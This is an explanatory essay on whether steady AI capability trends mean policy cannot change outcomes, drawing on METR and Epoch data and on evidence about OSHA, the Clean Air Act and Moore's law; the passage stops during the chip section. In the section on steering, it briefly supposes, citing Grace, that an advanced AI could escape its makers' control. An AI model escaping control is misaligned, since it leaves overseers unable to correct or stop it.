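# Do smooth AI capability trends mean that policy cannot change the outcome?

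## The argument from steady progress to inevitability

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course, which society can do little to change. Historians and sociologists have debated it for generations, usually with mills, railways and steam engines in mind. In the 2020s the idea returned in discussions of artificial intelligence. Several measures of what AI systems can do have risen steadily for years, and some people conclude from this that laws, treaties and company decisions cannot change where AI is going.

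The graphs show trend lines, which are curves that researchers fit to past measurements of a single quantity. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it, exponential growth appears as a straight line. Extrapolation extends the line into the future, assuming that whatever produced it continues. An intervention is a deliberate act meant to change a technology's course, such as a law, a treaty, a subsidy, an export control or a company's decision to pause. Judging an intervention means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, and much of the disagreement over inevitability is about counterfactuals.

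### What the trend lines measure

The most widely shared trend line comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model completes with a stated success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. On a task that takes people time t, the model's estimated chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula equals one half when t = h. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works alone. When a model with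 a two-hour horizon succeeds on a two-hour task, it is typically several times faster than a person.

Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is an input to AI progress. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, tracks it for the largest language models. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, so the growth in compute partly reflects companies' decisions to spend more.

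Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many standard tests into one number. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. Because the scale has no natural zero, a doubling time would be meaningless, so Epoch AI gives the pace in points per year.

The newest time horizon figures come from a November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its older set of tasks, and the update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, although most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

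| Measure | Recent value | Recent pace | Earlier pace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | About one working week (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) | Doubles every 3.6 months | Doubled about every 7 months, 2019 to 2025 | Faisal; METR (2026) |
| Training compute | About 10,000 times the 2020 level | Grows 5× a year, doubling every 5.2 months | Same rate since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | Rises 14 points a year | Rose 6 points a year for models without "reasoning" training | Epoch AI |

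A doubling time of 3.6 months means that time horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at seven months. The estimated doubling time is more robust than the estimated time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the spread between people.

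### The inference, premise by premise

People seldom write the argument out. In full it runs like this:

1. AI capability has risen along smooth curves for years.
2. The curves stayed smooth through many events and policies.
3. So AI capability does not respond to policy.
4. So policy cannot change the outcome.

The argument is appealing. Between 2019 and 2025 there was a pandemic, a chip shortage, the first broad American controls on selling AI chips to China, a widely signed open letter asking for a six-month pause, and the European Union's AI Act, yet these events are hard to see on METR's graph. The steadiness also makes sense, because AI progress is the sum of thousands of small improvements by many firms, and a setback in one place tends to disappear in the total.

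The table already contains two breaks in trend, meaning lasting changes in a line's level or slope. The doubling time of the time horizon has roughly halved. The capabilities index began to climb more than twice as fast from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four capability measures and found one in three of them. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies had not aimed their recent training at such conditions. It also cautions that it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, too little to rule out a break. But if Epoch's explanation is right, capability sped up only where companies directed their effort, so the trends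 depend partly on companies' decisions.

Forecasters who relied on the long-run trend underestimated recent progress. Cotra (2026) gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. On January 14, 2026, Cotra calculated that the trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and guessed 24 hours to allow for a recent speed-up. By early March, METR had estimated the time horizon of one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours (with a margin of error from 5 to 66), and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative.

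Some of the smoothness also depends on the choice of axis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on the chart. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader point that no available measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius, so "exponential" describes the measure at least as much as the capability itself. These findings don't make the progress unreal, but they do mean that a straight line is weak evidence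 for an underlying law of nature.

The larger problem is the inference from smooth curves to the claim that capability does not respond to policy. The doubling time can depend on how much money companies spend, how many chips they can get, and what the law allows. The data cover only the conditions that actually held, so the argument must also assume that the trend would stay the same under policies not yet tried. The graph cannot support that assumption. Between 2019 and 2025, for example, no government capped the computation that a company could put into a training run, so the data do not show how such a cap would affect the trend.

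A more modest version of the argument is still reasonable. If a series of mild policies had no visible effect on the trend, another mild policy probably won't have one either, which is a reason not to expect much from a disclosure rule. But the earlier policies may still have had effects. Some could have sped up progress while others slowed it, leaving the trend steady, and we can't rule this out without an estimate of what would have happened without them.

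The boldest forecasters tend to state the missing premise, that no one deliberately slows AI progress, as a condition. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will likely arrive during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also call for such a slowdown, which suggests they think the trend can be changed. Their forecast does more than extend a past trend. It relies on an estimate by METR that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being unsurprising, and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The public can check little of this, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of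 the evidence METR found most informative. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the new trend has different causes from the old one, so past steadiness is a less reliable guide to whether progress will speed up or slow down.

### Arrival, timing and outcome

"Policy cannot change the outcome" combines three claims: that policy cannot change whether a technology arrives, when it arrives, or what it does to people. Only the third is about the outcome in the strict sense. Someone can hold any of these claims and reject the others, and the evidence for each is different.

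A policy can delay a level of AI capability even if it cannot prevent it. Suppose the time horizon is one working week. Reaching one working year, about 50 weeks, would take between five and six doublings, or about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If a policy returned the doubling time to the seven months of 2019 to 2025, it would take over 39 months. AI would still reach the same level, but more than a year and a half later. The value of that delay depends on how people use it, and it would help very little if the policy slowed safety research and lawmaking as much as it slowed AI.

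The trend lines show little about outcomes. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, and most jobs are not like that. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) lists optimists, doomsayers and chief executives who have all used METR's chart, then points out that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

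Benchmarks may greatly overstate the length of the tasks that AI can complete in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based time horizons with horizons on the work that staff at OpenAI and Google give their models. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than those for OpenAI's work and 41 times longer than those for Google's. Naam calculated these ratios by converting one index into another, so they may not be exact, but their direction agrees with METR's own finding that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Employers, courts, regulators and customers also influence how rising test scores affect people's lives. Even if policy could not change the capability trend at all, it could still affect who may use the models, for what, and who pays when they do damage.

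### The case from history and competition

There are better arguments for determinism than the trend graphs. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) uses almost no trend data. Its authors, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation "to a first approximation". They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

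Barnett and his co-authors begin with simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton held that such multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Barnett and his co-authors see the pattern in AI as well. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 did not exist until about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022.

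Proponents of inevitability also cite isolated societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed apart from his own for more than 10,000 years, and it had irrigation, street grids, currency, the concept of zero, tax officials and a standing army. If peoples who never met arrive at the same solutions, the argument goes, the problems must do much to determine which solutions societies adopt.

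The last and most important part of their case is competition. They argue that when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", those who abstain fall behind and attempts to forbid it fail. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but failed to curb the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. They set aside nuclear power because coal and gas could take its place, and human cloning because any advantage would take decades or centuries to show. They argue that AI, which could in principle do any task, has no substitute and brings advantages quickly.

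The political scientist Allan Dafoe had worked out a theory of this mechanism ten years earlier, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), under the name "military-economic adaptationism". In this theory, some combinations of tools and institutions make a society richer or stronger in war. Societies with those combinations conquer their neighbours, outgrow them, or frighten them into imitation. Over time, ways of life converge on whatever competes well, even if nobody wants that result. Dafoe's version is more careful than most determinism because it limits where the theory applies. Engineers, firms and governments may have plenty of room to choose over a decade, while civilisations have much less over several centuries. The theory also implies that this pressure weakens wherever competition does, for instance where rivals can verify that they are all holding back.

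These arguments mostly support the claim that a technology will eventually arrive, and only over long periods. Barnett and his co-authors concede that its timing can change, writing that barriers "only delay the inevitable" and that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Their own example of convergence is also evidence against fixed timing. Spain and the Aztec empire may have been developing along the same path, but in 1519 Spain had steel, gunpowder and ocean-going ships and the Aztecs did not, and that difference in timing did much to decide the outcome for the Aztecs.

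In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, disputes the evidence for convergence. He observes that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, although they built paved roads and could have pushed carts by hand. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state bureaucracy, another item on the Mechanize list. The list leaves out these cases where societies did not converge. Drago also calls the thesis unfalsifiable, since its defenders can say that whatever humanity declined to build must not have offered a decisive advantage. He is half right. The thesis could be tested fairly if someone specified in advance which technologies offer a "quick, overwhelming advantage". But in discussing cloning, the Mechanize essay says only that one generation is too short a time to tell, and gives no date by which continued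 abstention would count against the theory.

### What simultaneous invention shows

Of the three kinds of evidence, simultaneous invention is the one people most readily apply to AI. They argue that if one laboratory stops, another will do the same thing a few months later. This limited claim is correct. If Bell had gone into another line of work, Gray would still have invented the telephone.

But the example covers only interventions that leave some inventors unaffected. Suppose ten laboratories are working toward a discovery, and each on its own would make it at random, about once in ten years. Together they can expect it in one year. Removing one laboratory lengthens the expected wait by about six weeks, which hardly anyone would notice. A rule that halves the rate at which all ten work doubles the expected wait to two years, and a rule that cuts every rate by nine-tenths raises it to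 ten years. The laboratories are just as replaceable under these rules, but the delay still occurs because there is no unaffected laboratory to replace the others.

Simultaneous invention shows that single inventors are replaceable, but not that a measure binding all of them would fail. Hall and Héroult made their discovery in the same year because the same prerequisites had come within reach of both, so anyone who controlled a prerequisite could have delayed them both. The same limit applies to the smoothness of the AI trend lines, because averaging over many firms evens out problems that strike one firm at a time, but not a change that reaches every firm at once, such as a shortage of an input they all need.

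A determinist can reply that no measure will ever bind everyone, because each country gains by cheating and suspects the others of doing so. This is a serious reply, and the obstacles to an agreement on AI are bigger than usual because the economic stakes are enormous, experts disagree about the danger, and the agreement would have to come fast. But a determinist who makes this reply has moved from claiming that policy cannot affect AI progress to predicting that governments will not adopt the policies that would. Neither the trend lines nor the telephone patents are evidence for that prediction. The relevant evidence is the record of whether rivals have restrained themselves, above all with nuclear weapons.

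### Steering, and the case against inevitability

In 2025, many people in the AI industry took the middle position that nobody can stop the technology but people can steer it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave this position its best-known wording in an April essay on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Amodei called the progress of the underlying technology inexorable, but held that people can change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose and the way they introduce them to society.

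This position accepts the claim that arrival is inevitable but rejects the claim that the outcome is fixed. On the remaining claim, about timing, it is less settled than the slogan. The essay describes a race between interpretability and the growing power of models, and recommends export controls on chips partly because they might give interpretability more time. That recommendation makes sense only if policy can change the dates, at least for some countries. Steering in general also depends on changing the timing. Getting a defensive technology before a dangerous one requires speeding up the first relative to the second, which is possible only if rates of progress respond to where money and talent go. Anyone who believes in steering must therefore reject the premise that capability trends are unaffected by people's decisions.

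Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, also rejects the arrival claim, or at least the confidence behind it. Her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists technologies that people could have pursued for gain but largely left alone, several of them in medicine and genetics. She also questions whether AI is an arms race. The winner of an arms race is better off for having won, but if an advanced AI would escape its makers' control, the first country to build it gains nothing. This matters for Dafoe's mechanism, which selects for what makes a competitor stronger. The mechanism has less force only if competitors expect the technology to ruin them, and governments that see AI mainly as a source of growth and military power do not expect that.

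Grace has since asked whether people who say nobody can slow a technology think that funding, input prices and regulation have no effect on how fast it develops. If they do, they should also think that nobody can speed it up.

Hardly anyone believes that. Mechanize clearly doesn't, since its essay ends by recruiting engineers to "accelerate the inevitable". Drago emphasizes the recruiting and suspects that the founders need talented people to believe in inevitability in order to hire them, but a commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of how people argue over AI's future, describes a less personal version of the worry, in which the belief that transformative AI is coming itself creates pressure to build it first. Where that happens, the trend is steady partly because people saw it and invested in the expectation that it would continue.

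Drago's examples of deliberate acceleration support the same conclusion. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal. Google published its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when it could have kept the idea secret. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations, and Drago says it released ChatGPT even though most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago may exaggerate in concluding that the field is decades further along as a result, since rivals had similar ideas, and here the point about replaceable inventors supports the determinists. But public money and company strategy helped produce these curves, and nobody can tell from a curve's straightness how much of its slope is due to them.

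## Workplace injuries and air pollution: policy effects hidden in steady declines

Critics of regulation cited steady trends as evidence that policy has no effect long before anyone measured AI models. Deaths at work and air pollution have both fallen in the United States for generations, and in 1970 Congress passed major laws on both. One law created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces federal workplace safety rules, and the other, the Clean Air Act, required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits for common pollutants. Scott Alexander discussed a chart of each decline in Slate Star Codex's *Does Reality Drive Straight Lines On Graphs* (2019). Neither chart shows an obvious bend after the policy began, and people often conclude that the policy made no difference. Economists have studied both laws with methods that can test this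 conclusion better than a chart can.

### The argument from the charts

The workplace version comes mostly from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. In a Mercatus paper, *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health*, Leeth (2012) traced workplace deaths from 37 per 100,000 workers in 1933 to 18 when OSHA began and 8 in 1992. Leeth and Hale (2013), in *Evaluating OSHA's Effectiveness and Suggestions for Reform*, call the later fall "a continuation of a trend that began long before 1970". Among the causes they give are better safety technology and the movement of workers from factories and mines into safer service jobs. Workers' compensation insurance, which covers injured workers and costs large firms less if their safety record improves, also gave employers a bigger financial reason to prevent accidents than OSHA's penalties did. Employers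 paid nearly $72 billion for this insurance in 2010, while the penalties OSHA proposed that year came to less than $150 million.

The evidence for the law looks even weaker for sulfur dioxide, a gas from burning coal. According to the Mackinac Center's *Analyzing National Air Quality Trends*, average readings at 21 urban monitors fell by about 40% between 1962 and 1969, and the national average fell by more than 60% between 1974 and 1997. That is about 7% a year before the Clean Air Act and 4% a year after it.

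The 2011 Money Illusion blog post *Did OSHA save lives?* correctly concludes only that nobody can assume from the workplace chart that OSHA helped merely because injuries fell. The stronger claim, that OSHA did not help, requires an estimate of what injuries would have been without it. In the chart, that estimate is an extension of the pre-OSHA trend line, so the claim depends on whether the trend would have continued without OSHA.

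### Looking for a break in trend

Statisticians test for a break by fitting a line that can change at the date of the policy, T:

log(y) = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T)

Here y is the death rate in year t, and D is 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards. The coefficient b is the yearly rate of change before the policy, c is any sudden step when it starts, and d is any change in the yearly rate afterwards. The test finds no break if c and d are small relative to the year-to-year variation in the death rate.

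The workplace death rate does seem to have fallen faster after OSHA was created. By Leeth's own figures, it fell 2.2% a year before OSHA and 3.5% a year in the 23 years after. (Leeth spreads the earlier fall over 33 years, but 1933 to 1970 is 37 years, which lowers the earlier rate to 1.9% and makes the difference larger.) The change is hard to see on the usual chart because it has no logarithmic axis, as the blog Angry Bear complained. On an ordinary axis the line appears to flatten slightly, because deaths per 100,000 workers fell by 0.51 a year from 1933 to 1970 and by 0.45 a year from 1970 to 1992.

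None of this proves that OSHA worked. The break in the trend is evidence that something changed around 1970, but OSHA was not the only change. Many states also made workers' compensation more generous at about that time, and the shift out of dangerous industries continued. From 1993 to 2010 the decline was back to 1.9% a year.

Some breaks in a trend come only from changes in how the data were collected. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Workplace fatalities per 100,000 workers, 1970–2013* lists 9.0 deaths in 1990 and 4.9 in 1995, an apparent fall of more than 11% a year, but the first figure comes from a sample of workplaces and the second from a full count of deaths.

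Whether injuries were already declining before OSHA also depends on the measure. In manufacturing, injuries serious enough to cause lost working time rose from about 12 per million hours in 1963 to 15.2 in 1970.

The charts also do not compare a time without policy to a time with it. Massachusetts required guards on factory machinery in 1877, and most states had workers' compensation laws by 1920. HumanProgress' *Air Pollution Is Falling Steeply* stresses how much the air improved before 1970 and credits "local municipal action", meaning smoke ordinances that cities began to pass in the late 19th century. If that is right, earlier regulation caused part of the steady decline before 1970.

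### Inspections by lottery

A comparison group gives a better counterfactual than an extended line. It consists of similar firms or places that the policy did not reach. Researchers measure the change in each group and subtract:

effect = (change in the group with the policy) − (change in the comparison group)

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a recession or better machinery. It is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the policy. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups did so in the years before the policy.

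Inspections are hard to study this way because inspectors go where accidents have happened. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than others, which makes inspections look harmful. But injuries also tend to fall after a bad year even without an inspection, which makes inspections look effective. Inspecting workplaces chosen at random removes both problems.

From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not picked. Injuries fell 9.4% and injury costs fell 26% relative to the comparison group. The 95% confidence intervals, which appear to be in logarithmic units, correspond to falls of 2% to 16% in injuries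 and 8% to 40% in costs. The evidence that inspections reduced both is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the reductions is uncertain.

Levine (2012) told Congress that the team counted insurance claims instead of using the injury logs that firms keep for OSHA because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs. After OSHA fined a few large plants for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled. A chart of those logs would have made enforcement seem to increase injuries. Levine also reported that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years, which was as long as the team could follow it.

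The study was not quite a randomised trial. The researchers did not have the full list from which the agency drew names, so they could not compare the inspected workplaces with those the lottery passed over. Instead, they chose workplaces of similar industry, region and size for comparison. For that reason the U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study rated its causal evidence "moderate", while noting that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

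The result may also leave out some of OSHA's effect. Firms in the comparison group had to obey the same safety rules and knew that an inspector might come, so the comparison would miss any injuries that the rules or the fear of a visit prevented in both groups. However, the firms were all in dangerous industries in one state, and inspections may reduce injuries less elsewhere. Leeth and Hale accept, citing the California study, that inspections have cut injuries by about 4%. They claim that OSHA was not the main cause of the decline, which is compatible with Levine's result.

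### Dirty counties and clean ones

The Clean Air Act accidentally created comparison groups. The EPA set a ceiling for each pollutant, and factories faced stricter rules in "nonattainment" areas, where the air exceeded it. In *Air Quality, Infant Mortality, and the Clean Air Act of 1970*, Chay and Greenstone (2003) compared particulates, the dust and soot in the air, across 401 counties. From 1969 to 1971, particulates followed similar trends in counties above and below the ceiling. From 1971 to 1974, they fell by 20 micrograms per cubic metre in the counties above it and by 3 in the others. Chay and Greenstone estimate that about 1,300 fewer infants died in 1972 as a result.

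Even the national decline in particulates was uneven. Levels fell from 95 micrograms to about 60 between 1970 and 1990, and almost all of the drop came in 1971–73 and 1980–82. Chay and Greenstone attribute the 1971–73 drop to the Act and most of the later one to a recession.

Two-thirds of the fall in the dirty counties came between 1971 and 1972, but the EPA announced the ceiling only in April 1971, and states had until January 1972 to submit their plans. In *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act*, Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues (2022) doubt that the new rules could have worked so fast. Chay and Greenstone had anticipated this objection. Sales of a common device for filtering smoke doubled in 1971, and a supplier told them that a plant could order one that year and run it the next, so some firms may have acted before they had to. The gap over the whole decade is smaller, but its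 timing is easier to defend. Aldy and colleagues put the extra fall in nonattainment counties at 9 to 10 micrograms, or 11 to 12%.

A second problem is how counties were assigned to groups. Until 1978 the EPA judged whole regions, so one dirty county could put all its neighbours in the nonattainment group. Chay and Greenstone could not obtain the official list and sorted counties by their pollution readings instead. Cropper, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of the clean air act on particulate matter*, tried both methods for 1969 to 1978. Particulates fell by 10.2 micrograms more in nonattainment counties than in attainment counties when they used the official list, and by 6.0 more when they sorted by readings. The larger estimate is less trustworthy because the two official groups were not on parallel trends before 1972.

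Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, show why. The official list put only 47 of the 309 counties they could follow in the clean group. These were mostly rural places where pollution was already low and flat, while the other counties had begun to clean up before the rules arrived. They therefore found no causal effect of the official 1972 designations. When they grouped counties by pollution readings instead, the groups did move in parallel at first and an effect appeared, which suggests that regulators concentrated on the dirtiest counties regardless of their official designation. The evidence is firmer from 1978, when the EPA began to judge each county separately.

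| Pollutant | Period | Extra fall where rules were stricter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates | 1971–74 | 17 micrograms | Chay and Greenstone |
| Particulates | 1970–80 | 9–10 micrograms (11–12%) | Aldy and colleagues |
| Particulates | 1975–88 | 6–7 micrograms | Cropper and colleagues (2025) |
| Ozone, July peaks | 1977–87 | 8% | Aldy and colleagues |
| Smaller particulates | 1990–2000 | 11–13% | Aldy and colleagues |

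Sulfur dioxide is the exception. Greenstone (2004), in *Did the Clean Air Act Amendments cause the remarkable decline*, applied the same kind of comparison to a fall of about 80% over three decades and concluded that the county designations had played a minor role. Most of the tests could not rule out an effect of zero. Greenstone had found large effects on particulates a year earlier, so the method does not always show that regulation worked. The null result is partly due to thin data, since only 62 counties had usable readings for 1975 to 1980. For 1987 to 1992, with 203 counties, sulfur dioxide fell 7 to 11% more in the counties with stricter rules.

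### How an effect disappears into the line

The charts and the comparisons can both be right, because a real effect may be small beside the trend. Suppose injuries are falling 3% a year, and a programme that cuts them by 9.4% reaches every workplace at an even pace over ten years. The programme then lowers injuries by about 1% a year, so the annual decline goes from 3% to about 4%. After ten years, 100 injuries have become 67 instead of 74. The decline then returns to 3% a year, but injuries stay 9.4% lower than they would have been without the programme.

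A test for a break could easily miss the true change in slope, which is about 1 percentage point. If injuries typically stray 5% from the trend line in any one year, and we have ten years of data on each side of the policy, the estimated change in slope has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Researchers usually want an estimate about twice its standard error before they report a break, so most of the time they would report none.

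OSHA inspects only a small share of workplaces. Federal and state inspectors made 92,704 visits in 2011, and OSHA covers about eight million workplaces, so the average workplace has slightly more than a 1% chance of a visit each year. If each visit cuts injuries by 9.4% for five years, about 6% of workplaces benefit at any time, and national injuries are about half a percent lower than they would otherwise be. That reduction is too small to see on a chart, but it may still be worth having, since Levine put the savings in medical costs and lost earnings at very roughly $230,000 per inspection.

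Many policies also take effect slowly. The 1970 Act required a 90% cut in emissions from new cars by 1975, but the government repeatedly postponed the deadline, to 1983 for some pollutants and 1985 for another. The standards also covered only new cars, and older ones stayed on the road until their owners scrapped them. A law like that changes the trend gradually over 20 years, so there is no single year in which to look for a break.

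The pollution chart in Slate Star Codex may also mark the wrong year. Its line is at 1990, when Congress amended the Clean Air Act. One reader pointed out that the standards for the four pollutants on the chart date from the 1970s, so both sides of the line show pollution under federal regulation. Another replied that 1990 still mattered, because the amendments set up a market in sulfur dioxide permits to reduce acid rain. Both are right, so the chart compares an earlier version of the law with a stronger one and cannot show what either did compared with no law at all.

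### The feedback account

Alexander also suggests that a trend may be steady because people react to it. The idea came from computer chips, where manufacturers treat the trend as a target. The American public might likewise insist on air that is 2% cleaner every year. If pollution fell 10% in one year, campaigners would get bored and nothing more would happen for five years. If it fell only 1%, angry voters would threaten to remove the politicians responsible, who would hurry through a measure to deliver the other 1%. Pollution would then stay close to the 2% trend almost regardless of events, much as a thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature in changing weather. The effect of policy would not be visible in the trend, even though the trend depended on it.

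Under this account, a measure affects something other than the level of pollution. If someone invents a cheap way to clean factory smoke, politicians can relax emissions rules for cars that year. Cars then become cheaper while pollution follows the same trend as before.

Readers objected that this concedes the sceptics' point, because if another measure would have replaced the Clean Air Act, the Act made no difference to pollution. Alexander answered that the replacements would have been less efficient, and that the decline would probably have stopped if the government had ruled out all the replacements as well. The readers could fairly dispute his first claim, since the chart doesn't show that the Act was more efficient than whatever it displaced. His second claim is stronger. One law among many possible laws is replaceable, just as one inventor among many is, but it doesn't follow that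 pollution would have fallen with no laws at all.

Alexander worries that the account could become "a fully general excuse" for any policy that failed. The danger is real. Particulates fell in two bursts with little progress between them, which looks nothing like a steady 2% a year, yet a defender could say that campaigners lost interest after each success. The account therefore has to make predictions that could fail. If it is right, political effort should rise after bad years and slacken after good ones, costs should change even when pollution does not, and the trend should be less steady where people have no means of pushing back. Alexander presents the idea as a reason for caution and offers no such evidence that it is true of clean air.

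For AI, the feedback would probably work against a restraining policy. Voters who pushed for cleaner air wanted what the Clean Air Act was meant to achieve, whereas AI companies want capability to rise. If a rule made training more expensive, they might spend more to stay on the trend, and the rule would then affect their costs rather than their models' capability. That would support the determinist's argument, but only while companies can afford the extra spending and can buy what they need with it.

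### Telling a useless policy from a hidden effect

If a policy has no effect, outcomes in places with and without it should keep moving together. Randomisation gives the cleanest test, because chance alone decides who gets the policy. When a policy isn't randomised, researchers can use a comparison group whose earlier trend was parallel. They can also compare cases close to a legal threshold, as Chay and Greenstone did with counties just above and just below the particulate ceiling. Such counties are much alike except in how strictly the law treats them.

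When a policy eventually reaches everyone, staggered adoption can help show whether it worked. American states passed workers' compensation laws one after another, from the 1910s until Mississippi acted in 1948. If accidents fell in each state soon after its own law, rather than everywhere at once, a national boom or a new machine would be an unlikely explanation. One of Alexander's readers proposed the same test for clean air laws in different countries. The test can mislead because governments choose when to act. If they act when accidents are at their worst, accidents may fall afterwards even if the law has no effect.

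A finding of "no effect" also counts against a policy only if it is precise. An estimate of zero, give or take 1%, would be good evidence that an inspection programme is useless, but a margin of 15% would make the same estimate compatible with Levine's 9.4%. Several studies of OSHA from 1979 to 1991 found no effect on injuries, but none of them was randomised or, in Levine's judgment, had another way to ensure that the inspected firms resembled the rest.

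All these methods have difficulty measuring the effect of a rule that applies everywhere at once. The ozone study behind the 8% figure in the table also found that ozone fell 11 to 13% across all the counties between 1977 and 1982, possibly because of nationwide rules. Comparing counties cannot show whether those rules were the cause, because it subtracts any change the counties had in common. Aldy and colleagues know of no study with a proper comparison group that measures the effect of national car standards on air quality. *What Do Economists Have to Say about the Clean Air Act* (Currie and Walker, 2019) credits the Act and the EPA with a large part of the improvement in American air quality. That may well be right, but the county comparisons alone cannot establish it.

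A rule that bound every AI company in one country would raise the same difficulty, and researchers would have to compare that country with others. This would be harder than comparing counties, because chips, AI researchers and published ideas cross borders, so the rule could change AI progress in the other countries too.

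## Computer chips and solar panels: steady curves that depend on effort and demand

People make transistors smaller and solar panels cheaper, and their speed depends on how many of them work on the problem and how much of the product customers buy. Most trend charts plot progress against the date, which makes it easy to mistake time for the cause. If effort and sales grow steadily, the product improves steadily, and the chart looks the same as it would if progress needed neither. Chips and solar panels are useful cases because economists have measured effort and sales as well as the results.

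### Moore's law as a forecast and a target

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, asked how many components a company should put on a chip to minimize the cost of each component. Adding components spread the chip's cost over more of them, but a bigger chip was more likely to have a defect that ruined it, so the cost per component was lowest at some intermediate number. Mollick (2006) recounts that Moore plotted this number on a graph with five points, saw that it had doubled every year, and forecast that it would keep doing so for at least ten years. This became known as Moore's law.

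The forecast was quite accurate, but Moore changed it in 1975. He calculated that the number of components on a chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1960. Smaller components accounted for a factor of 32, larger chips for a factor of 20, and cleverer design for the remaining factor of about 100. Moore thought cleverer design could add little more, and predicted a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) reports that memory chips then improved faster than the new forecast, and people began to quote a doubling time of 18 months. Mollick concludes that Moore's law is a series of different laws, and that it seems so accurate partly because people revised it as the industry changed.

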